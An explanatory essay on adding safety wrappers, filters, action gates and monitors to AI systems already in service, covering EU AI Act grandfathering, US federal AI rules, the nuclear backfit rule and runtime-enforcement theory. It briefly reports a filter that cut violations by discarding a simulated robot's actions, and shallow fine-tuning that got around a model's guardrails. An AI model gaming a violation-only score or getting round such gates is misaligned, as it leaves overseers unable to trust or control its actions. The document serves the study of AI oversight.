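# Safety requirements for AI systems already in service: writing rules that can be met without changing the system

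## What counts as a retrofit, and what counts as changing the system

In AI, a retrofit is a safety measure added to a system after it has entered service, without changing the trained model. It might check what goes in or comes out, limit what the system may do without a person's approval, or record what the system did. Legislatures and standards bodies tend to set safety rules after the systems concerned are already in use, when rebuilding them is often not an option. Retraining a large model is expensive, and many organisations cannot retrain the model they depend on because they do not own it, but they can usually add safeguards around it.

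That definition depends on a line between the model and everything around it, which people draw in different places. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a similar term and 43 of an AI model. They propose narrow definitions for present-day AI. The model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, which specifies exactly how to calculate an output from an input. The system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration and other components that connect them. These definitions suit retrofits well because they put the line roughly where control passes from one party to another.

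### A claims assistant and its parts

A hypothetical insurer has run a claims assistant since 2024. The assistant answers customers' questions, sends them email and pays claims. The insurer wrote the assistant's software but not the language model it uses, which belongs to another company and runs on that company's computers. The assistant sends each request to the model over the internet and gets text back. The insurer cannot alter the model and can do little more than stop paying for it.

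Under EU law, a provider develops or commissions an AI system and places it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The insurer is both. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study of the EU's main AI law, describes a close parallel in which a company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose system that it licenses and reaches through an API (an interface through which one program calls another). That company becomes the provider of the recruiting tool, although it changed nothing inside the system it licensed.

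The weights are at the centre of the assistant. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A large language model has billions of them. The next layer is the decoding settings, which govern how software picks the next word fragment after the model has computed a score for every candidate. The best-known setting is temperature. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so the top-scoring fragment is picked nearly every time at a low temperature and less often at a high one.

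Instructions and configuration include the system prompt (text the operator puts before every conversation), the documents the assistant can look up, and any cut-off used to turn a score into a decision. Tools are the functions that turn the assistant's text into action, here email and payment, and permissions set how far the assistant may use each one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats permissions as a clear place to intervene and recommends cutting each one to the minimum the task needs.

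The user interface comes next, followed by the people and procedures around it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) shows how the human roles might be divided in a hiring system: a hiring manager judges whether to rely on the system for each applicant, a technician watches its aggregate performance, and compliance officers look into reported fairness problems. A claims department could assign the same roles to its own staff.

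| Part | In the claims assistant | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The other company's language model | The model's developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has released the weights |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, maximum length of a reply | Whoever calls the model, within the developer's limits |
| Instructions and configuration | System prompt, policy documents, score cut-offs | The system's provider, and often the deployer through a settings page |
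| Tools and permissions | Email; payments up to a set sum | The system's provider and the deployer |
| User interface | Chat window, notices, a button for reaching a person | The system's provider |
| People and procedures | Claims handlers, escalation rules, audits | The deployer |

Users change almost none of this. They type into the interface, and Sun and colleagues class that input as data passing through the system rather than part of it.

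The way providers sell models complicates drawing the boundary around the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. But Sun and colleagues point out that commercial providers often bundle the weights with their own safety filters, content moderation and system prompts, and call the whole package a model. An insurer that uses such a package over the internet cannot separate its parts, so a retrofit has to leave the whole package unchanged.

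### Where a retrofit can go

Most retrofits are wrappers. A wrapper is software that sits around an AI system and reads, blocks, alters or records its inputs and outputs. A filter is a wrapper that decides whether to allow, block or change an input or output before it passes through. A filter for proposed actions is called an action gate. A monitor observes and records behaviour so that a person or another program can respond, but does not itself block anything. If the assistant proposes to pay €40,000 into a bank account that the customer added this morning, an action gate holds the payment, while a monitor lets it go through and raises an alert.

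A control point is a place in the path between user, model and world where an operator can install a wrapper. *FALC* (2026), a guide for forensic investigators, sorts the software in an AI system by whether it runs before the model (input checks, prompt templates, document lookup), during the model's execution (tools, memory) or independently of the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps. It puts input filters where the agent takes in information, permission gates where it acts, and tamper-evident logs everywhere.

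The insurer has at least four such places. It can intercept the customer's message before it reaches the model, the reply before it reaches the customer, the email before it reaches the mail server and the payment instruction before it reaches the bank. Qi and colleagues also call for checks on an agent's plan before the agent acts. The insurer can run those checks only if the plan appears in the model's output, because it has no control point between the model's input and output.

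A filter may itself contain a trained model, which makes the definition slightly less clear. Sun and colleagues' tables allow that a filter with trained parameters could count as part of the AI model in some cases, but elsewhere they class filters as components of the system. Their rule for sorting trained parts seems to settle the question. Parts belong to one model when they produce a single inference together and cannot do so alone. A separate classifier that reads the assistant's draft replies can produce an inference alone, so it is a second model, and adding it is a retrofit.

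Retraining counts as changing the system because it alters the weights. CERRE describes a personnel department that periodically retrains its screening model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups as a side effect. Replacing the model keeps the wrappers but changes the model inside them. A recall withdraws the system from its users.

An exemption leaves the system as it is and changes only whether the rule applies to it. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after it. An insurer with an exempt system would therefore have an awkward incentive to make its retrofit look minor. It is unclear whether the claims assistant is high-risk, because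 Legal 500's summary of the high-risk list mentions risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not paying claims.

### Four hard cases

If the insurer adds a line to the system prompt telling the model never to promise a payment before a claims handler has approved it, that is a retrofit, because the weights and everything else stay the same. It is not a wrapper, because the line only adds to the model's input and nothing checks the output. The model may still promise a payment before it is approved.

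A prompt edit can also be a major change, even though it leaves the model untouched. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, in an explanation quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

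Courts can take the same view, so leaving the underlying model unchanged may not be a defence. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app built on a third party's language model. Its two developers argued that the capacity to produce sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. A Shanghai court convicted them in September 2025, relying on their changes to the system prompts, their configuration of the safety constraints and the design of the app.

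Changing a decision threshold leaves even more of the system as it was. Suppose the assistant gives every claim a fraud score between 0 and 1 and pays claims that score below 0.7 without review. If the insurer lowers the cut-off to 0.5, every claim gets the same score as before, but those between 0.5 and 0.7 now go to a person. This is a retrofit, and its effect is unusually easy to study because the insurer can count how many of last year's claims the new cut-off would have sent to review.

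Raising the cut-off to 0.9 to save on staff would also leave the model unchanged, but it should not count as a retrofit because it isn't a safety measure. CERRE gives a similar example from hiring, in which a personnel department lowers the shortlist cut-off and adjusts the ranking criteria through the vendor's settings page. CERRE notes that this may change the system's risk profile without any change to code or training data.

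A router, which is software that decides where each request goes, is harder to classify. The insurer might use one to send all questions about injury claims to a second, newer model. The old model would still handle other requests unchanged, but the insurer would have replaced it for injury claims, and it is clearer to say so than to call the whole arrangement a retrofit. The insurer could learn little about the new model from its earlier tests of the old one on injury claims. If the router instead sent those questions to a claims handler, or to a fixed message with a phone number, it would be a filter, because no second model would be involved.

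Some models also have routing inside them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a trained component sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks. Sun and colleagues count this component and the sub-networks as one model because they are not designed to work separately, so changing the routing would change the model.

A partial replacement can also disrupt the parts left in place. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, on the ward, uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. If an update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, the ward system may get worse, because its makers validated it on the old scores. The insurer would have the same problem if its old model used the new model's answers to make payment decisions.

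Fine-tuning is further training on a modest amount of data. One popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter that attaches to them. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model, even though it looks like an add-on, because it works by adjusting the model's parameters and has no use on its own. On that view, a fine-tune is never a retrofit, however small.

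EU regulators instead measure the size of a change by computing power. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will generally presume a significant change to a model when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and that it expects few current modifications to reach that threshold. A small fine-tune falls far below it. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Sun and colleagues cite work in which shallow fine-tuning at minimal cost got around a model's safety guardrails.

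artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* stresses that the threshold is only indicative, and that the governing question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may have changed substantially. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has looked at measuring the change in behaviour directly. All of this concerns when a modified model becomes a new one in law. For retrofits the stricter line seems right. Once the weights move, every earlier test of the model is open to doubt.

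EU law has a separate test for whole systems, called substantial modification, which covers later changes large enough to make the high-risk rules apply afresh. The test does not depend on whether the change is a retrofit. CERRE lists reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds, along with fine-tuning, among the changes that could affect a system's compliance.

### What the insurer can meet, and what it can show

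The insurer can change the instructions, thresholds, permissions, wrappers and staff around the model, but not the model itself. A rule that no payment above €5,000 may leave without a handler's approval looks easy to meet this way, because every payment passes through a control point that the insurer owns. A rule about what went into the model's training data looks out of reach, because no wrapper can alter that. A rule that the assistant must not mislead customers falls somewhere between, and it is not obvious how far a filter on the replies would satisfy it.

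One way to show that a rule has been met is a safety case, a method from older safety engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. It has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the payment rule, the claim is that no large payment goes out unapproved, the evidence is the gate's test results and logs, and the argument has to show that no payment can bypass the gate.

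Lee and colleagues also point out that when a third party maintains the model, it may update the model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it has just vouched for. The insurer is in exactly this position. A retrofit leaves the model as it was, but the model company has not promised to keep it that way.

Good records help to a degree. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's documentation duties into plain questions, including which vendor's model and version the provider used, and how the provider adapted it if it did no training of its own. The insurer can answer both on the day it installs its retrofit. If the model company releases a new version a month later, the payment gate will still work, but the insurer's test results for the assistant's answers will apply to the old model, which its customers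 no longer use.

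## Which existing systems a new rule reaches

For any new rule, the insurer first asks whether it covers a system that has been running since 2024. Legislatures have four main ways of answering this, and one law may use several.

Rule-makers can exempt existing systems until someone changes them, give them until a fixed deadline to meet the same requirements as new systems, or apply the rule to old and new systems immediately. They can also make compliance a condition of continued operation, so that the operator has to switch off any system that falls short. Exempting existing systems, whether permanently or until a stated date or event, is called grandfathering.

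A new rule can set the same date as a deadline for compliance or as a condition for continued operation. An operator who misses a deadline has broken the law and may owe a fine, but the system can keep running until an authority steps in. If the rule sets a condition, an operator who hasn't met it by that date must stop the system, even if no one has noticed.

### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The EU uses the first three techniques. *Article 111* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sorts existing AI into four groups, each with its own dates. Legislators rewrote part of the article in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

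| Paragraph | What it covers | Cut-off | What happens to older systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI components of large EU databases, such as those for visas and asylum | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| 2 | Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly; systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| 3 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
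| 4 | Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Must meet the marking duty by 2 December 2026 |

Paragraph 1 covers the EU's own databases and sets the latest date in the article. Until then, the Act's requirements are mainly taken into account when those databases are periodically evaluated and when legislators revise the laws that established them.

Paragraph 2 is the true grandfather clause, exempting a system until its design changes significantly. Its cut-off is the day the high-risk rules begin to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The old text had a single cut-off of 2 August 2026. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were running late, and the delay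 enlarged the exempt group. For example, a hiring tool that goes on sale in mid-2027 now qualifies for the exemption, though it would have missed the old cut-off.

Suppose the insurer also built a high-risk system in 2024 to price health insurance. If the insurer never changes the system, the high-risk duties will never apply to it, but other laws, such as data protection law, still will.

A public authority with a similar tool must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone changes the design, and so must the tool's provider. The cut-off was postponed but this deadline was not, so public bodies now have two years and eight months after the cut-off for Annex III uses and two years for regulated products, instead of the original four years. This stricter treatment makes sense because people assessed by a public authority can rarely go elsewhere.

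Paragraph 4 gives providers of generative systems four extra months to start marking AI-generated output, but it mentions only systems placed on the market. Paragraph 2 also covers systems "put into service", which includes those built for the provider's own use. The insurer built its claims assistant for itself, so it arguably never placed the assistant on the market. Read literally, paragraph 4 gives the insurer no extra time, and the marking duty has applied to the assistant since August 2026. The narrower wording may be a drafting mistake, but it would be risky for the insurer to rely on that.

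No exemption covers a system that does something the Act prohibits. The original bans have applied to old and new systems since 2 February 2025. The bans that legislators added in 2026, on AI-generated sexual imagery of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, apply to old and new systems from 2 December 2026.

### One copy sold in time

The exemption in paragraph 2 is broader than it looks because it applies to a "type and model" of system, according to Recital 39 of the amending regulation (part of the explanatory text before the articles). If a provider lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it may keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards with no additional obligations or certification, as long as the design remains unchanged.

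A vendor could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and its five-hundredth in 2032, and both would be exempt. This exemption is hard to defend as protection for existing customers, because the 2032 customer bought the system long after the rules took effect.

The language comes from physical products and fits software awkwardly. A scanner has a model number, and each scanner is a unit. With software, it is less clear what a unit is when every customer logs in to the same hosted copy, or how long a tool remains the same model when its vendor updates it every week. The recital defines neither term. Recitals guide courts in interpreting EU law but are not binding on their own, and the article does not mention types and models.

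Recital 39 also applies two standards to change. New units are exempt as long as the design "remains unchanged", but the full rules apply only after a "significant change". If the vendor of a hiring tool adds a better activity log, its existing customers keep their exemption because the change is minor. It is unclear whether the vendor can sell the improved tool to new customers under the exemption. The sensible reading of "unchanged" is "not significantly changed", since otherwise every security patch would end exempt sales.

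### Would a safety wrapper end the exemption?

In 2029 the insurer wants to add a filter to its pricing tool that would hold any quote more than 50 per cent above the customer's last premium and send it to an underwriter. This seems like the sort of retrofit a regulator should want, but if it counts as a significant design change, the insurer will become subject to the whole high-risk regime.

The Act does not define "significant change", but Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements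 before it goes into use.

The definition fits exempt systems badly. The pricing tool never had a conformity assessment, so its owner cannot have planned for any change in one. The tool has also never had to comply, so it has no record of compliance for a change to affect. CERRE notes a similar gap in general-purpose systems, which also lack the assessed baseline the test requires.

On a literal reading, the insurer's filter triggers the full rules. The word "affects" covers improvements as well as deterioration. CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral, since even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class can count. CERRE's list of changes that could affect compliance includes both filters and human oversight. The filter changes what some customers receive and who decides it. It could also make things worse for some of them, because older customers will wait longest for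 a quote if their premiums rise fastest.

The other reading starts from product-safety law, where the concept originated. In the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, the Commission asks, among other things, whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. CERRE's rule of thumb is that a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. The filter is itself a protective measure. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, has a definition that mirrors the AI Act's. In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission asks whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate.

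The second reading seems better for a filter that only holds or blocks outputs. It would be strange if an exemption meant to avoid disruption penalised owners for making their systems safer. But calling something a safety wrapper doesn't settle whether it counts as a redesign. A filter that rewrote premiums would be much closer to one, and a router that sent difficult cases to a new pricing model would be closer still. The insurer's best defence would be evidence that risk has not risen for any group of customers, which a trial on last year's quotes could help provide.

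The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal with which systems are high-risk, not with substantial modification. CERRE, whose study drew on support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, suggests lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. Medical-device regulators already publish worked examples and a flowchart for software changes, which they wrote for the very similar problem of old devices in a transition to new law.

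The insurer can install the filter without ending the pricing tool's exemption if it does so before 2 December 2027, because paragraph 2 counts only changes made from that cut-off date on.

After that date, the owner of an exempt system is in some ways worse off than the owner of a new one. The provider of a new system can include planned filters in its initial conformity assessment, and later additions within that plan do not count as substantial modifications. If the provider goes beyond the plan, the Blue Guide says it need not repeat tests on the parts that the change does not affect. The owner of an exempt system has no such plan and may have no earlier tests to reuse, so it has more reason to leave its system unchanged.

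Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A clinic that put its own filter around a diagnostic tool it had bought might therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

### Older general-purpose models

The company behind the claims assistant's language model falls under paragraph 3. If its model was on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to produce technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks.

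Some of these duties concern things that happened years ago. A company may not have recorded where all its training data came from, and it cannot easily take one author's books out of a finished model. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or remove the influence of particular data from their weights (unlearning) where this is impossible for past actions, where some of the information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and training summary.

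Where a provider cannot correct what it did in the past, the Commission accepts an honest account of it, which the provider can give without changing the model's weights. One weakness of this arrangement is that missing information is a ground for relief, so a company that kept poor records has a better claim to relief than one that kept good records. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to test such claims by requesting information and evaluating models, and to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

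The guidelines also treat change very differently from the rules on high-risk systems. In the Commission's view, a model remains the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, however much its own provider develops it afterwards. A company could fine-tune a 2024 model in 2026 and still keep the 2027 deadline for older models. This is generous, but it avoids the problem of the pricing tool, because the company does not lose its extra time by improving its product. It also does little harm, since the extra time runs out in August 2027 anyway. The guidelines give no end date, however, for the relief from retraining.

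### Rules that governments set for themselves

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which lets federal agencies keep using "high-impact" AI only if they follow minimum risk practices. High-impact AI is, broadly, AI whose outputs serve as a basis for consequential decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, agencies had 365 days to document these practices and had to safely discontinue any high-impact AI that did not comply.

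An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, but the agency must publish the waiver, track it centrally and report it to OMB. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the waiver process came from the Biden administration's earlier memo, but the explicit requirement to publish is new.

An agency can follow most of the minimum practices even when it cannot alter the system. These include testing, impact assessments, monitoring for adverse effects, staff training, fail-safes, an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback. Setting up an appeal process, for example, does not require access to the model's weights.

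The deadline fell on 3 April 2026, and FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation, the largest number FedScoop reported, including AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department filled in all nine compliance fields for these uses. It also retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, which took them outside the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

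Other agencies' inventories did not fully support their claims. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate anything for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk. A few agencies appeared to have missed the deadline.

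This account comes mostly from the agencies themselves, and a completed inventory field is weak evidence that a safeguard works. Still, it suggests that a stop-use rule can make agencies act, including by switching systems off. Some agencies reclassified their uses, which is easier than adopting the required practices because a use that is not high-impact needs none of them.

Later decisions made the stricter requirements easier to avoid. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support applicant evaluation and pre-offer quality control probably falls outside the stricter category. In October the Department of Homeland Security went further with an updated policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in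 its AI directive, even the list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). With a waiver that broad, a stop-use rule works only if that official grants waivers sparingly.

Canada's Treasury Board limited its Directive on Automated Decision-Making to systems that federal departments developed or procured after 1 April 2020. When the Board strengthened the directive in 2023, it gave departments a year to make systems already in use meet several of the new requirements. Departments must also update a system's impact assessment when its functions or scope change, so a change leads to reassessment rather than the loss of an exemption.

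The second version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, in force since December 2025, moved towards a fixed deadline. It covers AI uses that are already running but gives agencies longer to deal with them than with new ones. Of these approaches, it probably gives agencies the least reason to leave an old system untouched, because the deadline applies whether or not they change the system.

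### The case for exempting old systems

One of the three main premises of the argument for grandfathering is reliance. People built or bought these systems lawfully, so changing the rules afterwards is unfair to them and discourages investment. This is a strong point if a rule comes as a surprise. But the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years before the high-risk rules apply, so anyone who launches a hiring tool in late 2027 will know the rules in advance. The job applicants it ranks also never agreed to bear the risk.

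Exemptions for existing systems also rest on the premise that adding a safeguard to a finished system usually costs more than designing it in, and that some requirements are impossible to meet afterwards. This is often true, but it is a better argument for giving old systems a lighter requirement or more time than for exempting them. For the pricing tool, the expensive parts of the AI Act may be those about training data. Keeping a log and giving customers a person to complain to are much cheaper, but the exemption in paragraph 2 covers these duties too.

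The third argument is continuity, since a hospital that has to switch off a working alarm system because its paperwork is incomplete may harm its patients. This is a good argument against abrupt shutdowns, but a deadline several years away gives the hospital time to prepare. The American experience is somewhat reassuring, since Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of operation and kept 90.

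Even if all three premises hold, grandfathering can lead people to keep old equipment longer. Economists have studied this side effect for decades, mostly in pollution control. They use the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for rules that are stricter for new equipment than for old. Howard Gruenspecht argued in 1982 that tighter emission standards for new cars could raise pollution for a time, because they make new cars more expensive and so people keep their old, dirtier ones longer. Robert Stavins reviewed the subject in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) and concluded that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment, make regulation less cost-effective, and in some conditions cause more pollution than no regulation.

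The US Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments put the strictest standards on new power plants and on old plants that underwent major modification. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running and to describe their upgrades as routine maintenance, and the government spent years in court with them over whether those upgrades were major modifications.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI. Software does not wear out, so an exempt system could stay in use longer than any car. But competition pushes firms to adopt better models quickly, and many firms do not control the model they use. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model in a hiring system with a newer one. If that counts as a significant change, the exemption ends even if the customer did not want the new model. The incentive to freeze a system is probably strongest for specialised tools that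 a company runs on its own computers, where a new conformity assessment would be expensive and nobody else can force an update. The incentive is also more harmful there than it would be for a car, because it discourages safety fixes.

### The nuclear backfit test

US nuclear regulation offers an alternative to exempting all old installations. Reactors run for decades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) often learns about new hazards after a reactor is built. Its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, defines a backfit broadly as a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that is needed to meet a new or amended NRC requirement, or a new NRC interpretation of an old one. The version that the NRC adopted in 1988 required it to justify each backfit.

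Ordinarily, the NRC had to show that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justified the direct and indirect costs. Its analysis had to consider, among other things, the change in risk to the public, the cost of installation and downtime, the safety effects of making the plant more complex, and whether differences in plants' design or age made the requirement less relevant or practical.

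This test did not apply where a backfit was necessary for adequate protection of the public, or to bring a plant into line with its licence or existing rules. In those cases the NRC could not reject a backfit on grounds of cost. An earlier version of the rule was unclear on this point, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC used the adequate-protection exception to order plants to prepare for the loss of all normal power and cooling. Operators did this largely with portable pumps and generators, without redesigning the reactors.

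Article 111 already has something like the adequate-protection route, because the Act's bans apply to every system regardless of age or cost. But it lacks the ordinary test, which the NRC would have applied to each high-risk duty separately. Article 111 instead exempts the pricing tool from all of those duties together.

For the pricing tool, a duty to retrain the model on better-documented data would probably fail the test because of its cost. A duty to send extreme quotes to an underwriter might pass. A duty to keep a log might fail even though it is cheap and useful, because the extra protection may be too small to call substantial. A regulator who borrowed the test for AI would do better to drop the word "substantial" and ask only whether the benefit justifies the cost.

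The larger difficulty is measuring the benefit of a new requirement. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a new pump lowers the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, but nobody can yet estimate as confidently how much harm a filter on insurance quotes would prevent. An AI regulator that had to prove its case for every old system might therefore impose very little.

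## What can be enforced from outside a system

When a rule applies to the claims assistant, the insurer has to meet it without changing the model. Whether a wrapper can do that depends heavily on the rule's logical form. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory more than twenty years ago for ordinary programs that an operator could watch and stop but not rewrite, and most of it also applies to AI.

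### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions that a system takes. The assistant's trace for one morning might be "email Anna, pay Anna €2,000, email Ben". Any beginning of a trace is a prefix, so the email and payment to Anna form a prefix of that trace. Theorists usually allow infinite traces, since a running service has no planned last step.

A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace that breaks a rule in a way no later action can put right. For example, the insurer's rule is that payments above €5,000 need a handler's approval. Once the assistant has paid out €8,000 without approval, the rule is broken whatever happens next. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, so each breach happens at a definite step. Informally, a safety property is a rule that something must never happen. The harm need not be serious, so a ban on exclamation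 marks in emails is also a safety property.

A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a reply to every complaint. However long the assistant has left a complaint unanswered, it could still reply later, so no prefix of its behavior is bad and an observer can never declare the rule broken.

### What a filter can do by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that track a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider calls this execution monitoring, although an execution monitor is a filter, because it blocks. It can use information about what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

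Schneider showed that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. It has to judge each run on its own, because it observes only one. It cannot allow a forbidden beginning that later steps might make acceptable, because the program might stop before taking them. And it has to reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps. Any rule that can be enforced within these limits is a safety property.

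His standard example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The filter needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks any message in the second state. The insurer could use the same design to stop the assistant from emailing outsiders once it has opened a medical report. Several such filters can run together and enforce all their rules at once, so the insurer can add a filter for each new rule.

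A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. If every complaint must get a reply within 14 days, reaching day 15 without one is a bad prefix. Schneider gives the equivalent for access to a shared resource, where a maximum waiting time replaces a guarantee that nobody waits forever.

A deadline makes a breach detectable, but a filter may still be unable to prevent it. Schneider notes that mechanisms of the kind he describes cannot enforce some safety properties, and Basin and colleagues (2012) refined his account by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A filter can observe that day 15 has arrived but cannot prevent it. The insurer would need a wrapper that sends something itself, perhaps a holding message on day 13, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but might achieve little else.

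A filter can enforce a rule by blocking more than the rule forbids, or even by blocking every action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) came close to this by accident in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They scored a filter for a simulated robot only on violations, and it cut them by 98 to 100 per cent on five of six tasks. It did so largely by discarding the robot's actions, and the robot completed none of the tasks.

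### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines an effective enforcer as one that is both sound and transparent. A filter is sound if its output always obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. The robot filter's success does not count as enforcement under this definition because the filter was far from transparent.

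An edit automaton is a filter that can do more than stop a program. It can suppress an action that the program attempts, and it can insert actions of its own. This lets it report to the program that an action has gone through while holding that action back, then release it once the sequence of actions turns out to be legal. Databases do something similar when they make a group of changes visible only after the whole group is complete.

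An edit automaton can therefore enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues prove this for a class they call infinite renewal properties, in which an endless run is legal exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are legal, meaning that it keeps returning to a legal state. They also require that a program can decide whether any finite run is legal, and that doing nothing is legal. One example is a rule that lets the assistant repeat complete transactions any number of times, because the run is legal each time a transaction finishes.

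Even edit automata cannot enforce every rule. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. If the program uses only one file, the automaton can release the actions it is holding back whenever the program closes that file, because the run is then legal. But a program with two files could always open one before closing the other. Every file would eventually be closed, yet at least one would always be open, so the automaton could never safely release the actions.

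### When actions cannot be undone

For AI agents, the bigger problem is that many actions only work if they are actually carried out, as Ligatti and colleagues recognized. A filter cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's answer, and then decide whether to send it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) builds a theory around this limitation for agents that use tools. In it, a gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect, along with a record of the earlier actions that took effect. The gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another, but it cannot undo an action that has already taken effect.

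Ray's Theorem 1 identifies the rules that such a gate can enforce both soundly and transparently. Each rule must be a safety property, and the gate must be able to recognise good prefixes, which are the beginnings of a run that do not yet contain a breach. For the main version of the theorem, Ray assumes a gate with a finite set of internal states, a few stored data values and some counters, including separate counters for each recipient. Given such a recogniser, the gate is simple to build. It runs the recogniser alongside the agent and refuses exactly the actions that would complete a bad prefix.

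Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, then some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, so every beginning of it is also the beginning of a permitted trace. A transparent gate therefore has to allow each step of the forbidden trace. It ends up allowing the whole trace, so it is not sound.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The yes-or-no facts the gate consults, such as whether a recipient is approved, must always be correct, and the agent must have no way around the gate. Ray also counts a blocked action as having no effect on the world, which leaves out delays, retries and annoyed customers.

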